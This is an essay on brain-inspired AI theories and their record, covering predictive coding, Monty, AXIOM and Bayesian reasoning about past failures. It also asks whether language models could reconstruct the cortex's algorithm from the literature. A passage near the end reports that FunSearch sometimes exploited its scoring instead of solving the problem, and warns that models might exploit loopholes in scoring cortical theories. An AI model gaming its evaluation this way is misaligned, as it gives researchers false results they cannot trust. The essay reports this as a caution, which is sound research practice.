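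The comparison favours Monty in several ways. Monty received surface directions and curvature that its programmers had worked out how to measure, while the transformers received colour images with depth and had to find useful features themselves. The transformer in the forgetting test couldn't review old examples. Leadholm and colleagues say their method is closely related to one that robots use to locate themselves on a map. Robotics researchers had already adapted that method to recognise objects, so a program using it would have been a more informative rival than a transformer.

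Nobody has shown that Monty can handle much larger problems. The computation needed to recognise an object grows in proportion to the number of objects Monty has learned, so each recognition would take about 130 times as much with 10,000 objects as with 77. Leadholm and colleagues expect merging similar models to help. Their tests did not cover learning without labels, objects that move or have parts, or actions that change the world.

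The Thousand Brains Project's *2026 and Beyond* (2025) set out plans to expand the community, build a platform and add capabilities. At the same event, according to the project's *Meet Monty 2026* (2025), the team took questions about how soon Monty would learn language and the largest scale it had been trained at. So at the start of 2026 Monty was still a system for recognising objects, and most of the theory's claims about thought and language had not been tested in software.

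### Predictive coding reaches full-size photographs

Predictive coding has the equations that the thousand-brains theory mostly lacks, but for a long time networks built on them were small or performed badly. The best-known one, PredNet (2016), predicts the next frame of a video. Its designers trained it with ordinary backpropagation. In *Local learning is all you need*, Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026) describe PredNet's predictions as only slightly worse than those of a rival network of the time, at 38.9 against 42.1 on a standard measure. But the measure is logarithmic, so a gap of 3.2 means roughly twice the squared error.

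Networks trained with predictive coding's own learning rule have recently become much larger. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, trained networks of more than 100 layers, but only on easy problems, such as recognising handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. In the largest test so far, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, trained a network on full-size ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They believe they are the first to do this with a predictive coding network. Earlier work used a reduced set of 100,000 smaller images in 200 categories.

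Predictive coding networks usually learn with the output held at the right answer, as in Whittington and Bogacz's model. Kerjan's team instead nudged the output slightly towards the answer, let the network settle, then nudged it slightly away and let it settle again. The difference between the two settled states determined how the weights changed. A ten-layer network trained this way left the right category out of its five best guesses for 13.23% of photographs, compared with 12.20% for the same network trained with backpropagation. This error was 15.3% for AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012, and below 4% for the best networks by 2015.

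This is a real advance, but it provides limited support for the cortical theory. As the nudge gets smaller, the weight changes approach backpropagation's, so the experiment mainly shows that a predictive coding network can imitate backpropagation on a large problem. Training took 18 days on one processor instead of 36 hours. A faster version with a single nudge took 10 days and had an error of 14.02%. The predictions in this network also run from the image towards the label, whereas in Bastos's account of the cortex, higher areas predict lower ones.

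Gütlin and colleagues built networks that are closer to the theory. Each level predicts its future input from the level below and learns from its own errors. Backpropagation still works within a level, but no error signal passes between levels. The team trained these networks on videos without labels and compared their activity with brain scans of people looking at 515 photographs. They then compared the predictive network with two standard vision networks in each of seven visual regions. The predictive network resembled the brain more closely in seven of the 14 comparisons and was not significantly worse in any. Every trained version also resembled the brain more closely than a PredNet of about the same size in all seven regions.

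Two versions followed the classic equations more strictly by subtracting the prediction from the input. They lost 21 of their 28 comparisons with the standard networks and won two, doing especially badly in higher visual areas. At least in this design, that counts against the explicit subtraction that many people regard as the core of predictive coding. Gütlin and colleagues also report that their networks classify images much better than earlier predictive coding networks, which is a lower standard than competing with the best image classifiers. A network can also resemble brain scans without being able to do what the brain does.

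### Active inference and AXIOM

Active inference extends Friston's free-energy theory to choosing actions. VERSES, a company where Friston is chief scientist, has made the biggest commercial claims for it. In December 2023 it published an open letter to OpenAI's board in the *New York Times* that described its approach as a path to artificial general intelligence and invited OpenAI to help. A year later it announced that its software had solved the code-breaking game Mastermind in all 100 test games, while OpenAI's o1-preview solved 71%. But in 1977 Donald Knuth published a simple procedure that always solves the standard version of the game within five guesses.

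VERSES has a better result in AXIOM, which learns to play simple video games. Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues (2025) describe its four parts in *AXIOM*. The first groups pixels into objects, and the second sorts the objects into types. The third keeps a list of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing. The fourth learns which motion and reward tend to follow, given the player's action and nearby objects. If a ball does something that no entry explains, AXIOM adds a new one, and it later merges redundant entries. It learns from each frame as it arrives, without backpropagation, and chooses actions partly to reduce its uncertainty.

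On ten games, AXIOM scored better than popular reinforcement learning programs after 10,000 steps of play, which is very little for that field. However, the team that built AXIOM also designed the games. The games contain plain, single-coloured shapes that move smoothly and rarely interact, which matches the assumptions built into AXIOM. In most of the games, AXIOM did even better when the researchers set by hand the distance at which objects affect each other, but someone has to tune that distance for each game.

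Heins and colleagues say they haven't yet used AXIOM on control problems as complex as those typical of reinforcement learning. They released the code and the games, so other researchers can check the result and test AXIOM on games that VERSES didn't design. Success on harder games would support Friston's general account of what a brain is trying to do, but it wouldn't show how the cortex does it, because AXIOM has no counterpart of cortical cells or layers.

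### The record so far

| Theory or project | Best measured result | Conventional methods at the time | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No working learner** | | | |
| Marr's theory (1970) | None | No comparison possible | Influence on later theories |
| Blue Brain and Human Brain Project | Simulated 31,000 rat neurons; no learning task | No comparison possible | Ended; atlases, models and computing tools remain |
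| **Research models** | | | |
| Edelman's Darwin robots | Learned to choose blocks by pattern; a related robot won at Segway soccer | Simpler programs could do the block task | Brain-based robots continue as research |
| Spaun (2012) | 94% of digits | 99.77% | Larger research version; related company makes speech chips |
| **Worked in a narrow domain** | | | |
| Adaptive resonance | 100% of mushrooms | 95% for STAGGER | Small group of users |
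| Hierarchical temporal memory | 70.1 out of 100 for spotting anomalies | 69.9 for CAD OSE | Numenta changed direction |
| Recursive cortical network (2017) | 66.6% of reCAPTCHAs from few examples | 99.8% of the hardest ones from millions of examples | Vicarious sold in 2022 |
| **Still in development** | | | |
| Monty (2025) | 93.0% of 77 objects at new orientations | A transformer trained on 14 million photographs named objects about as well | Larger and more varied problems untested |
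| Predictive coding (2026) | 13.23% error on ImageNet | 12.20% for the same network with backpropagation | Close to backpropagation in accuracy, but 12 times slower to train |
| AXIOM (2025) | Beat standard programs on its makers' ten games after 10,000 steps | Lower scores with the same experience | Code public; harder games untested by its makers |

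## Why have these theories so rarely led to capable AI?

Many of these projects stalled because they had no learning rule that keeps working as a network grows. A lack of computing power and data also held some of them back, especially before about 2010. The other common explanations each apply to only a few projects. The more likely it is that someone would have succeeded if the published evidence had been enough, the more these failures count against the claim that the algorithm can be reconstructed from it.

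### Learning rules that fail in bigger networks

Bastos's version of predictive coding covers perception but not learning, and Spaun hardly learned anything while it was running. Other predictive coding networks do learn, but for years deeper ones performed worse. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) compared networks of different depths on CIFAR, a collection of small labelled photographs. With the usual method, accuracy dropped significantly as the researchers added layers. One possible cause is that errors shrink as they pass through the network. If each layer passed on a fifth of the error it received, a layer seven steps from the output would get about 1/78,000 of it, and its weights would hardly change. The researchers adjusted how much each layer's errors count and how the weights are updated, and their best version performed about as well as backpropagation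 at every depth they tried.

The thesis *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) still describes training networks of more than ten layers on datasets as large as ImageNet as the main challenge for predictive coding. Kerjan's team has since trained a ten-layer network on ImageNet. But in 2015, buying a bigger computer and adding layers would probably have made the network worse.

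Hierarchical temporal memory also had a learning rule. According to FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, LeCun, who built the first practical convolutional networks for recognising images, questioned in 2014 whether the rule minimised any objective function (another name for a cost function). Without an objective function, it's hard to tell whether a change to a large network has helped.

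### Too many theories, and where the right one might come from

The evidence fits too many theories, which explains why Hawkins, Grossberg and Bastos could give the same layers such different jobs, and why nobody has identified the cortex's algorithm. It is a weaker explanation for why the systems built from these theories performed poorly, because a theory that is wrong about the cortex can still be useful for engineering.

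More data might not have helped much, either, Samuel Gershman argues in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024), using the history of reinforcement learning. In 1981 and 1990, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published models of how animals learn associations, based on largely the same experiments. The second model used temporal-difference learning, the method behind the dopamine equation. Sutton and Barto had found this method by working out what problem a machine has to solve when it learns from rewards. If the animal data had been a powerful source of ideas, Gershman argues, they might have found it in 1981.

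This supports the weak reconstruction claim, since the data already existed and what was missing was a theory. It's less encouraging for the hope of finding the algorithm by combining neuroscience papers, because the missing idea came from thinking about machines.

### Which biological details to copy

Blue Brain is the clearest example of a project that copied biological detail without knowing what it was for. *A New Age of Computing and the Brain* (2020) calls mapping the human genome "trivial" compared with mapping the brain, because by the 1990s biologists had a comprehensive theory of what DNA does. Markram's group had no comparable theory for identifying which properties of a neuron mattered for learning.

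Convolutional networks show how useful it can be to leave details out. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima based an early version on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from cat visual cortex. He assumed that all the cells in a layer were copies of one another, responding to the same pattern in different places. Hubel and Wiesel had reported in 1959 that the cells varied a lot. Some responded to a patch of the visual field 4 degrees across and others to a patch 10 degrees across, and the patches also differed in shape.

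But the wrong assumption greatly reduces the number of weights that must be learned. A detector that looks at 5 by 5 pixels has 25 weights. It fits in 9,216 positions in an image of 100 by 100 pixels, so a separate detector for each position would need 230,400 weights.

Excess biological detail can't explain most of these failures, though. Spaun and Monty were designed around brain functions and leave out most of the biology, yet they can still do only a narrow range of tasks. Some biological details may also help. Srikanth Ramaswamy's group found in preliminary work that artificial networks learned better when their neurons fired at different rates, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*. He wants to find the level of detail that helps enough to justify the extra computing.

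### Did they avoid the tests everyone else used?

LeCun advised asking people who claim to have worked out the brain "what error rate they get on MNIST or ImageNet." (MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits.) He said hierarchical temporal memory had come nowhere near the best methods on any serious task. Numenta and the team behind AXIOM each later used a benchmark of their own design.

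Avoiding shared tests holds back even a good theory, because its makers find its faults later. Predictive coding researchers discovered the problem with depth by comparing their networks with backpropagation on the same pictures, and then they could work on it. Theorists can still fairly object that labelled photographs are a poor test of a system meant to learn from movement or from a continuous stream of data.

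Vicarious's work shows that a system can score well on a test without leading to capable AI. In 2014 LeCun dismissed the company as mostly hype and said its one demonstration was far behind ordinary convolutional networks. Three years later, Vicarious's recursive cortical network narrowly beat the best deep network on one test of reading text, but the network didn't lead to anything broader.

### What if the cortex has no single algorithm?

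Michael Arbib, a veteran brain theorist, doesn't expect one procedure to explain the brain. In *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)* (2025), he recommends studying "systems of systems", in which brain regions and smaller circuits combine to produce behaviour. The physicist Surya Ganguli takes a similar view in *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (2026). He describes the cortex, basal ganglia, thalamus and cerebellum as each having its own learning rules, and thinks AI may need a comparable division of labour to learn from less data.

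If the cortex runs several algorithms, a theory based on one of them should work on some problems and fail on others. This happened to adaptive resonance, which sorts things into categories, and to the recursive cortical network, which recognises shapes. However, most new methods in AI are narrow at first, whatever inspired them.

Spaun and Darwin X are a better test because both combined models of several brain regions. Neither learned broadly, so adding regions doesn't help much if the individual parts can't learn well. However, both models were small and may have had the wrong parts.

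### Was deep learning once in the same position?

People who defend cortical theories often point out that deep learning also looked unpromising for decades. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* dates networks with several layers to 1967 and modern deep learning to 2010. Quanta Magazine reports that limited computing power and a lack of funding held back the perceptron, a simple learning machine unveiled in 1958. Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues published their influential paper on backpropagation in 1986, but networks with dozens of layers became practical only with the hardware of the 2010s.

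The blog post *Machine Learning As a Fashion Industry* (2015) uses this history to defend hierarchical temporal memory. Its author had heard LeCun criticise the method for not beating any benchmarks, and objected that LeCun had spent two decades on convolutional networks that didn't beat any either.

LeCun remembers those decades differently. In the answers FastML collected, he says convolutional networks always held the record on MNIST, and that AT&T and NCR used one in 1996 in the first commercially viable system for reading cheques. He says results on most other standard image collections were "OK but not great" because those collections had too few training images. Convolutional networks took over once ImageNet supplied enough images and researchers learned to train very large networks on graphics chips. LeCun is not a neutral source, but the commercial cheque reader is good evidence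 that the method already worked for at least one practical task.

A cortical theory that works only on a narrow problem may therefore be at the stage convolutional networks had reached in 1996. Inadequate hardware or data might explain its narrow success, depending on when it was developed and what limited it.

Of these theorists, Marr was the most limited by computing power. Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* discusses Ajeya Cotra's median estimate that simulating a brain from birth to adulthood would take about 10²⁴ calculations. The fastest supercomputer of 2005 would have needed more than a century to do that many, and the computers of 1970 were far slower. By 2025, according to one estimate, 3 × 10²³ calculations cost about $200,000. At that price the full simulation would have cost roughly $700,000, and a well-funded project can now afford several.

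Predictive coding's failure to produce capable AI is partly excusable, because it has an objective function and a learning rule, and its results have recently improved on larger problems. But much of the improvement came from fixing the method, and training still takes much longer than with backpropagation. Deep learning also needed both better methods and better hardware before it succeeded, so a similar late success is still possible for predictive coding.

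Limited computing power is a much weaker explanation in the case of hierarchical temporal memory and adaptive resonance. Numenta was developing its software while deep learning took off on graphics cards that anyone could buy. Adaptive resonance had the same decades of faster computers as backpropagation but didn't improve comparably. Blue Brain had supercomputers but no learning task to use them on. Monty is too new to judge this way.

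Byrnes guesses that one consumer graphics card could train a brain-like system to human level from scratch. If he is right, it is harder to blame hardware for the limited results of recent work, because theorists have had nearly enough computing power for years and lacked the algorithm or the engineering. LeCun thought Hawkins and George had greatly underestimated how hard it is to turn such ideas into working systems.

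A good way to test the excuse would be to train a cortical model and a conventional network at several sizes and compare how fast their errors fall. Suppose the cortical model gets 80% of answers wrong and the conventional network gets 40% wrong. If each tenfold increase in computing halves the cortical model's errors but cuts the other network's by only a third, then after three increases the cortical model has the lower error rate, 10% against about 12%. A theory with results like that would deserve more time and money even while its model was still behind. If the model's errors stop falling as it grows, faster computers won't help.

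### Successes that no longer count as brain theories

The record also looks worse than it should because people stop thinking of a brain-inspired method as neuroscience once it works. Convolutional networks, for example, were inspired by the brain but are now seen as ordinary machine learning. Another example is John Hopfield's 1982 memory network, to which Ganguli traces some of the networks that preceded modern deep learning.

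Hassabis and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the brain is a rich source of new algorithms, partly because it is the only proof that human-level intelligence is possible. *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* gives a generous list of the field's contributions, including reinforcement learning, external memory inspired by the hippocampus, and even backpropagation, on the grounds that psychologists helped to develop it. Quanta Magazine, however, says backpropagation wasn't directly based on neuroscience.

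*Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* (2026) concludes that biology gave useful hints for methods such as reinforcement learning but never a complete derivation. Reinforcement learning also has deep roots in control theory, and its link to dopamine came later. Zhi-Hua Zhou, a machine learning researcher, says in *Inspired, but not mimicking* (2022) that researchers mostly get ideas about what to try from neuroscience and use mathematics and engineering to work out how to do it.

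The count of successes needs only a small correction. An estimate of how often brain research has helped AI should include convolutional networks and Hopfield's work, but also the forgotten brain-inspired ideas that failed, which nobody has counted. No theory of the whole cortex has yet produced a broadly capable machine. Convolutional networks are not an exception, because Fukushima was modelling part of the visual system.

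### How much should the failures change anyone's mind?

Suppose someone starts out thinking there's a 50% chance that today's literature is enough to work out the algorithm. If it is enough, they think there was still a 60% chance that nobody would have succeeded by now, because the synthesis is hard. If it isn't enough, they put the chance of failure at 95%, since somebody might have filled the gaps by luck or trial and error. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the literature is enough, given that everyone has failed so far:

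(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 39%

If they had expected only a 20% chance of failure with a sufficient literature, the answer would be

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

All these numbers are made up, but they illustrate the source of the disagreement. Two people who agree about what happened to Numenta and Blue Brain can still draw different conclusions if they disagree about how likely success was.

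Byrnes would choose a high chance of failure because he thinks simple ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, can take a long time to find. Someone who chose a low chance could reply that few people were looking for a better suitcase, while Hawkins, George and Markram spent decades working on the brain with a lot of funding.

Earlier theorists also had less literature to draw on. Marr's failure in 1970 is almost no evidence about whether the papers available in 2026 are enough. Suppose that once the literature is sufficient, somebody has a 5% chance of succeeding each year. If it has been sufficient for 20 years, the chance that everyone would have failed so far is about 36%, and the starting estimate of 50% that the literature is sufficient falls to 27%. If it has been sufficient only since 2023, when the big mouse cell atlases came out, the chance that everyone would have failed is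 about 86%, and the estimate falls only to 47%. The second case helps Hawkins less than it seems to, because he already thought in 2003 that no more data were needed.

The projects also weren't independent tests, since many of them lacked the same thing, and three are still going. Counting them as ten independent failures and applying the 60% and 95% figures to each would wrongly reduce a 50% estimate to 1%.

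### Can a nearly correct theory look useless?

Another reason Byrnes discounts the failures is that he expects brain-like AI to do nothing impressive until it is almost finished. Language models became useful quickly because they imitate human writing, whereas a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch. To get much attention, it would also have to do something existing AI can't, and existing AI keeps improving. He thinks most of the work comes before that point, so a theory could be on the right track and still have produced only toy demonstrations.

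One reader objected that evolution works in small steps, each of which usually has to be useful, so if the brain's algorithm consists of 20 innovations, a system with 10 of them should already learn fairly well. Another reader answered that engineers may not add the parts in the order evolution did. A modern steam engine copied piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in, even though its inventors improved it gradually from cruder engines that did run. Byrnes replied that he expects half a brain algorithm to do only what other methods can already do.

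He may be right, but his view is very hard to test, because a wrong theory also looks useless and stays that way. Hawkins, Friston and Grossberg could all use the same defence, though their theories disagree, and it gives none of them a reason to stop.

Byrnes compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. He says it takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, and very little more to get it well past that. But DeepMind could measure its programs' improvement before they beat any top players. By one reader's estimate, AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version, went from about the level of the 1,000th best human player to better than the best between hours 15 and 40 of its training.

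Cortical theorists could look for the same kind of progress on small problems. They could predict what each part of their theory should add, such as learning a new object from half as many examples, and then build the system with and without that part. A theory that kept passing such tests would have evidence in its favour long before a system built on it could compete with a language model.

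## Could language models assemble the algorithm from existing papers?

Nobody has time to read the 100,000 papers in Byrnes's overhang, but a language model can process them all. One team further trained a fairly small model on 1.3 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of neuroscience, the equivalent of 100,000 papers of 13,000 tokens each. If the missing synthesis mainly requires reading enough papers, a model like this might be able to produce it.

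A language model would have to extract findings from the papers, reconcile those that conflict, propose an algorithm, write it as code, and test it against data and on tasks. Models are already very good at writing code, so most of the doubt is about the other four steps.

### Predicting results with BrainBench

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tested whether models can tell how an experiment turned out. To build the test, BrainBench, they took 2023 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and changed the result in each, for example by replacing "increases" with "decreases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. The background and methods stayed the same, and the altered abstract still had to make sense. Neuroscientists altered 200 of the abstracts, and GPT-4 altered another 100. The test-taker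 sees both versions of an abstract and has to pick the real one.

The team didn't ask the models for an answer. They measured how surprising each version was to the model, using a quantity called perplexity. If the model gives the *n* tokens of a passage probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

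On the pairs that neuroscientists wrote, the models averaged 81.4% and 171 human experts averaged 63.4%, where chance was 50%. Counting only answers from people who rated themselves most expert on an abstract raised the human score to 66.2%. The models did much worse when they were given only the sentences containing the result, so they must have been using the background and methods too. The team found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. A small model the team trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, excluding preprints and the test items, also outscored the experts.

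This is good evidence for the weak reconstruction claim. If a model with 7 billion weights can usually predict the result of a new experiment from older papers, those papers contain information that specialists aren't using. Current models are far more capable than the ones Luo's team tested.

But whoever writes an abstract already knows the result, and probably chooses the background to lead up to it. Some of the clues in BrainBench therefore wouldn't exist before the experiment, and checking for memorisation doesn't remove them. The models also tended to find the same items difficult, with an average correlation of 0.75, so asking ten models is much less useful than asking ten independent experts. The correlation between models and people was only 0.15, which suggests that a person and a model could usefully correct each other.

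A later study, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), trained models on scientific text in reverse order, and the models still did very well on BrainBench. It concludes that language models are general pattern learners. A model may learn which methods and results tend to go together without being able to explain why, and a learning algorithm is an explanation. Luo and colleagues expect human experts to keep providing explanations.

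### From papers to a design

Language models can already find many of the contradictions between published papers. In 2024 Michael Skarlinski and colleagues at FutureHouse, a research non-profit, built a system that checks a paper's claims against other papers. It flagged an average of 2.34 contradictions per biology paper, and human experts agreed with 70% of them.

Settling a contradiction is harder. Experiments on spike timing in brain slices gave conflicting results partly because the fluid around the slices contained different amounts of calcium. A language model given every methods section might have identified calcium as a possible cause early on, but it could have confirmed this from papers only if someone had already varied the calcium and kept everything else the same.

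The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese non-profit led by Hiroshi Yamakawa, has a procedure for the next step, turning findings into a software design. Researchers first collect published anatomy into a map of which brain regions send signals to which. They choose part of the map and state what job it does. They then divide the job into smaller functions and assign these to regions so that the information each function needs can travel along a known connection. They reject any division that conflicts with other findings, and programmers build from those that remain.

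In 2022 Akira Taniguchi, Ayako Fukawa and Yamakawa followed this approach for the hippocampus and neighbouring regions. Their design combines the anatomy with a method robots use to map a place while tracking their own position. Yamakawa's group has since proposed using language models to speed up work on the literature.

The procedure suits language models because it leaves a record at each stage, so a person can check whether a paper reports a given connection. But people specify the overall job, and much of the detail, including how the finished software learns, comes from engineering. The anatomy only rules out designs that conflict with it. Bastos, Hawkins, Grossberg and George could all produce versions of their theories that fit the anatomy, so too many candidates for the cortex's algorithm would remain.

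### Searching for programs that fit behaviour

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes FunSearch, an early program search from Google DeepMind that uses a language model. The model writes a program, an automatic test scores it, and the model then modifies the best programs so far. FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a grid without any three lying on a line. Because the solutions were readable programs, the researchers noticed symmetries in them and used these to narrow the search.

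In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) adapted FunSearch to find programs that learn from reward as animals do. For each of three species, it found programs that predicted behaviour better than the best existing models. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) extended the method in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, using data from people, monkeys, flies and two groups of rats, all choosing repeatedly between options that gave rewards at different rates.

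Each program receives the last choice and its reward, updates its memory, and gives a probability for every possible next choice. Its score is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the choices the animal made. For example, if the animal made two choices and the program gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, it scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. This score is the reciprocal of perplexity, so it rewards much the same thing as BrainBench. The team kept half the subjects in each dataset out of the search and used them for the final scores.

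The best programs beat the experts' handwritten models by about half a percentage point on three of the datasets and by 5.8 points on the human one. On average they matched neural networks trained on the same data. But by a standard measure, they would take a programmer about 13 times as much effort to understand as the handwritten models, so the team ran a second search that rewarded simplicity and rejected any program whose fit fell below a set threshold. By the same measure, the simplest programs it found took about 59% as much effort to understand as the handwritten models, and most still fit the data better.

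One result concerns how people update the value of an option after trying it. In the usual model, a person who values a key at 40 and then gets 80 points from it raises that value part of the way, perhaps to 50. In the discovered program, 80 replaces 40, and the values of the other keys drift towards the recent average reward. Oddly, this predicts that a high reward on the last turn should make people stay with a key, but high rewards before that should make them switch. Those earlier rewards no longer count towards the key's own value, but they still raise the values of the other keys. The researchers went back to the data and found this pattern.

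The data already existed, so here a language model helped find something that people had missed. But the programs describe how rewards affect an animal's choices, not how its synapses change. Many synaptic rules could produce the same choices, and flies make theirs without a cortex.

Kasenberg and colleagues warn that a program that fits the data well may not match the brain's mechanism. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), which used the same underlying search system, gives a similar warning. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) tries to reduce the problem by combining the measure of fit with checks that human modellers usually make.

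### A search for a circuit with a known answer

Researchers can test whether a search finds the real mechanism if they build the mechanism themselves. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, used a simulated young zebrafish that turns to follow moving stripes. A language model wrote and revised programs to predict the activity of the 36 units in the fish's circuit. The search scored each program by its average error over 256 time steps.

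The best program was nearly ten times as accurate as standard forecasting methods. But its accuracy collapsed when the simulated fish saw a combination of movements that the search hadn't used. The program had left out most of the real connections between two stages of the circuit and relied on connections within the second stage that didn't exist.

The team then gave the search a list of which connections existed and the circuit's rough organisation, but not the connections' strengths or whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. The best program from this second search also worked for the new movements. It recovered which connections excite and which inhibit, along with their relative strengths, and its error on the effects of connections was less than a thirtieth of the first program's.

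This supports using published anatomy to guide a search. However, the search used a complete wiring diagram and noiseless recordings of every unit, which nobody has for the cortex. It also recovered a fixed reflex rather than a learning rule.

In another test, the team removed the visual input, and even the true circuit then predicted activity worse than a simple average did. A correct theory of the cortex could likewise score worse than a useless one if the data left out something important.

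### Searching for learning rules

Searches for learning rules have mostly used other methods. *Flexible inference of learning rules from de novo learning data* (2025) trained neural networks to infer how mice changed their choices while learning a new task, and scored the networks on how well they predicted data they hadn't seen. These changes depended on several earlier trials, so a rule that uses only the latest trial misses part of how the mice learned. Like Kasenberg's programs, these rules describe behaviour.

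In 2025 Basile Confavreux and his colleagues searched for learning rules at the synapses by simulating networks of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. They looked for combinations of four rules, one for each kind of connection between these neurons, that kept activity stable and realistic. They found thousands of very different combinations, many of which also let the network recognise stimuli it had already received. Realistic activity and a simple kind of memory are therefore not nearly enough to identify one set of rules. A language model could propose rules faster than this search did, but it would need better data to choose between them.

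A language model might also exploit loopholes in how its theories are scored. *AI Finds A Way* reports that FunSearch sometimes tried to exploit its scoring instead of solving the problem. In mathematics, researchers can usually tighten the test. Loopholes would be harder to spot in a score for cortical theories, because it would combine hundreds of experiments of uneven quality.

### How much of the research the models did

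Kasenberg and colleagues point out that AI-written code has already found new solutions to problems in mathematics and engineering. In those fields, a computer can usually score each attempt. They say AI for science has mostly avoided problems where a breakthrough would be a new explanation, which is what a theory of the cortex would have to be.

Even in the searches for models of behaviour and circuits, people did much of the research. Kasenberg's team chose the datasets, decided how to score the programs, and designed the analysis that confirmed the odd prediction about rewards. Lueckmann's team at first got programs written too differently to compare easily, so they had to build a standard test and write more specific instructions. Somebody asking a model for a theory of the cortex would likewise have to decide what counts as a good answer.

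### What the papers leave out

Suppose 20 laboratories look for an effect that doesn't exist, and each has a 5% chance of seeing it by accident. On average one will. If only that laboratory publishes, a model that reads every published paper finds one study in favour and none against. The other 19 results might be in notebooks that the model can't read.

Published errors can also spread. For decades, textbooks and reviews repeated that the human brain has about ten glia (cells that support neurons) for every neuron. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo and his colleagues counted roughly equal numbers. The training data of a model built before then would have contained the wrong ratio many times, mostly because writers copied each other. To catch such mistakes, a model would have to trace each claim to the original measurement and count that measurement once, however many papers repeat it.

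Species also differ, so someone who combined human dendrites with mouse wiring and rat learning rules might describe a cortex that no animal has. In 2020, Albert Gidon and his colleagues found that some dendrites in human cortex produce a kind of calcium spike that weakens when the input grows too strong. Nobody had seen this in rodents, which supply most of the evidence on plasticity.

Some things have never been measured, such as the learning rule for each pair of cortical cell types. A model could guess the missing results, and results on BrainBench suggest that it would often be right. But at the 81.4% accuracy of Luo and colleagues' models, it would get ten independent yes-or-no results all right only about 13% of the time. It would do better to identify the few measurements that would rule out the most theories, so that experimenters could make those first.

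### Research tool or discoverer?

Byrnes expects people to find the approach that replaces language models, using the models as research tools the way they already use search engines. He thinks models get most of their power from imitating what people have written, and do worse the further they go beyond it. He expects that a model that kept training on its own conclusions would lock in its mistakes and build new ones on top of them. In February 2026 he admitted that his earlier self would probably have been surprised by how much language models could do by then. He has stopped saying that they will plateau, but he still thinks that in some respects they will never match a human brain.

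Many AI researchers instead expect language models to take over AI research and find whatever comes next themselves. One of Byrnes's readers argued that without language models, we have little reason to expect a better approach within ten years, since neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's algorithm. Another suggested that a million copies of a model could each gain a week's experience and pass it on to their successor, as each human generation teaches the next.

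FunSearch found mathematical solutions that nobody had found before, which counts against a strong version of Byrnes's view. He can reply that people invented mathematics without any software to check their proofs. The disagreement is largely about how far a model can get without a reliable way to detect its mistakes.

Researchers can get some of that feedback by running code that learns. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search in which a language model rewrites the whole rule by which a program learns from reward. Researchers can test how well a program learns with each new rule, without waiting for a mouse experiment. Such a search could well find a better learning algorithm than any in use now, but nothing about the search would favor the cortex's algorithm. People who expect language models to discover the next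 approach could therefore be right even if the reconstruction claim is false.

Language models would also matter a great deal if Byrnes is right, because once somebody had the outline, a model could work through the overhang much faster than people.

### A fair test

An inexpensive first test would use a simulated network with a secret learning rule. Researchers could study the network with the methods neuroscientists use and write up the results as a few hundred papers, including some errors and leaving out some negative results. A language model would then have to work out the rule from the papers alone. If it failed, it would have little chance with the cortex. If it succeeded, researchers could remove papers until it failed, which would give some idea of how complete a literature has to be.

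Someone could run a historical test on real neuroscience by training a model only on text written before 2005 and seeing whether it proposed anything like grid cells. Luo's team has shown that a small model can learn from a chosen set of papers. Training a much more capable one would be expensive, though, and the questions put to it could reveal later knowledge.

The best test would be to have the model predict the results of cortical experiments that nobody has done yet. The model would read the literature up to a fixed date and submit its algorithm as code. Laboratories would then register their experiments before running them, favouring those for which existing theories predict different results, such as swapping the roles of neurons halfway through Francioni's task. Some experiments should be likely to show no effect, so that a model couldn't do well by always predicting one. The code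 itself would have to give a probability for each outcome. With 20 experiments that each had two equally likely outcomes, random guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

Neuroscientists and the same language model without its algorithm should also make predictions, for comparison. BrainBench suggests that a model can predict many results just from patterns in older papers. If the code did no better than the model alone, its predictions would be evidence that the model had learned the literature well, but not that it had found how the cortex learns.
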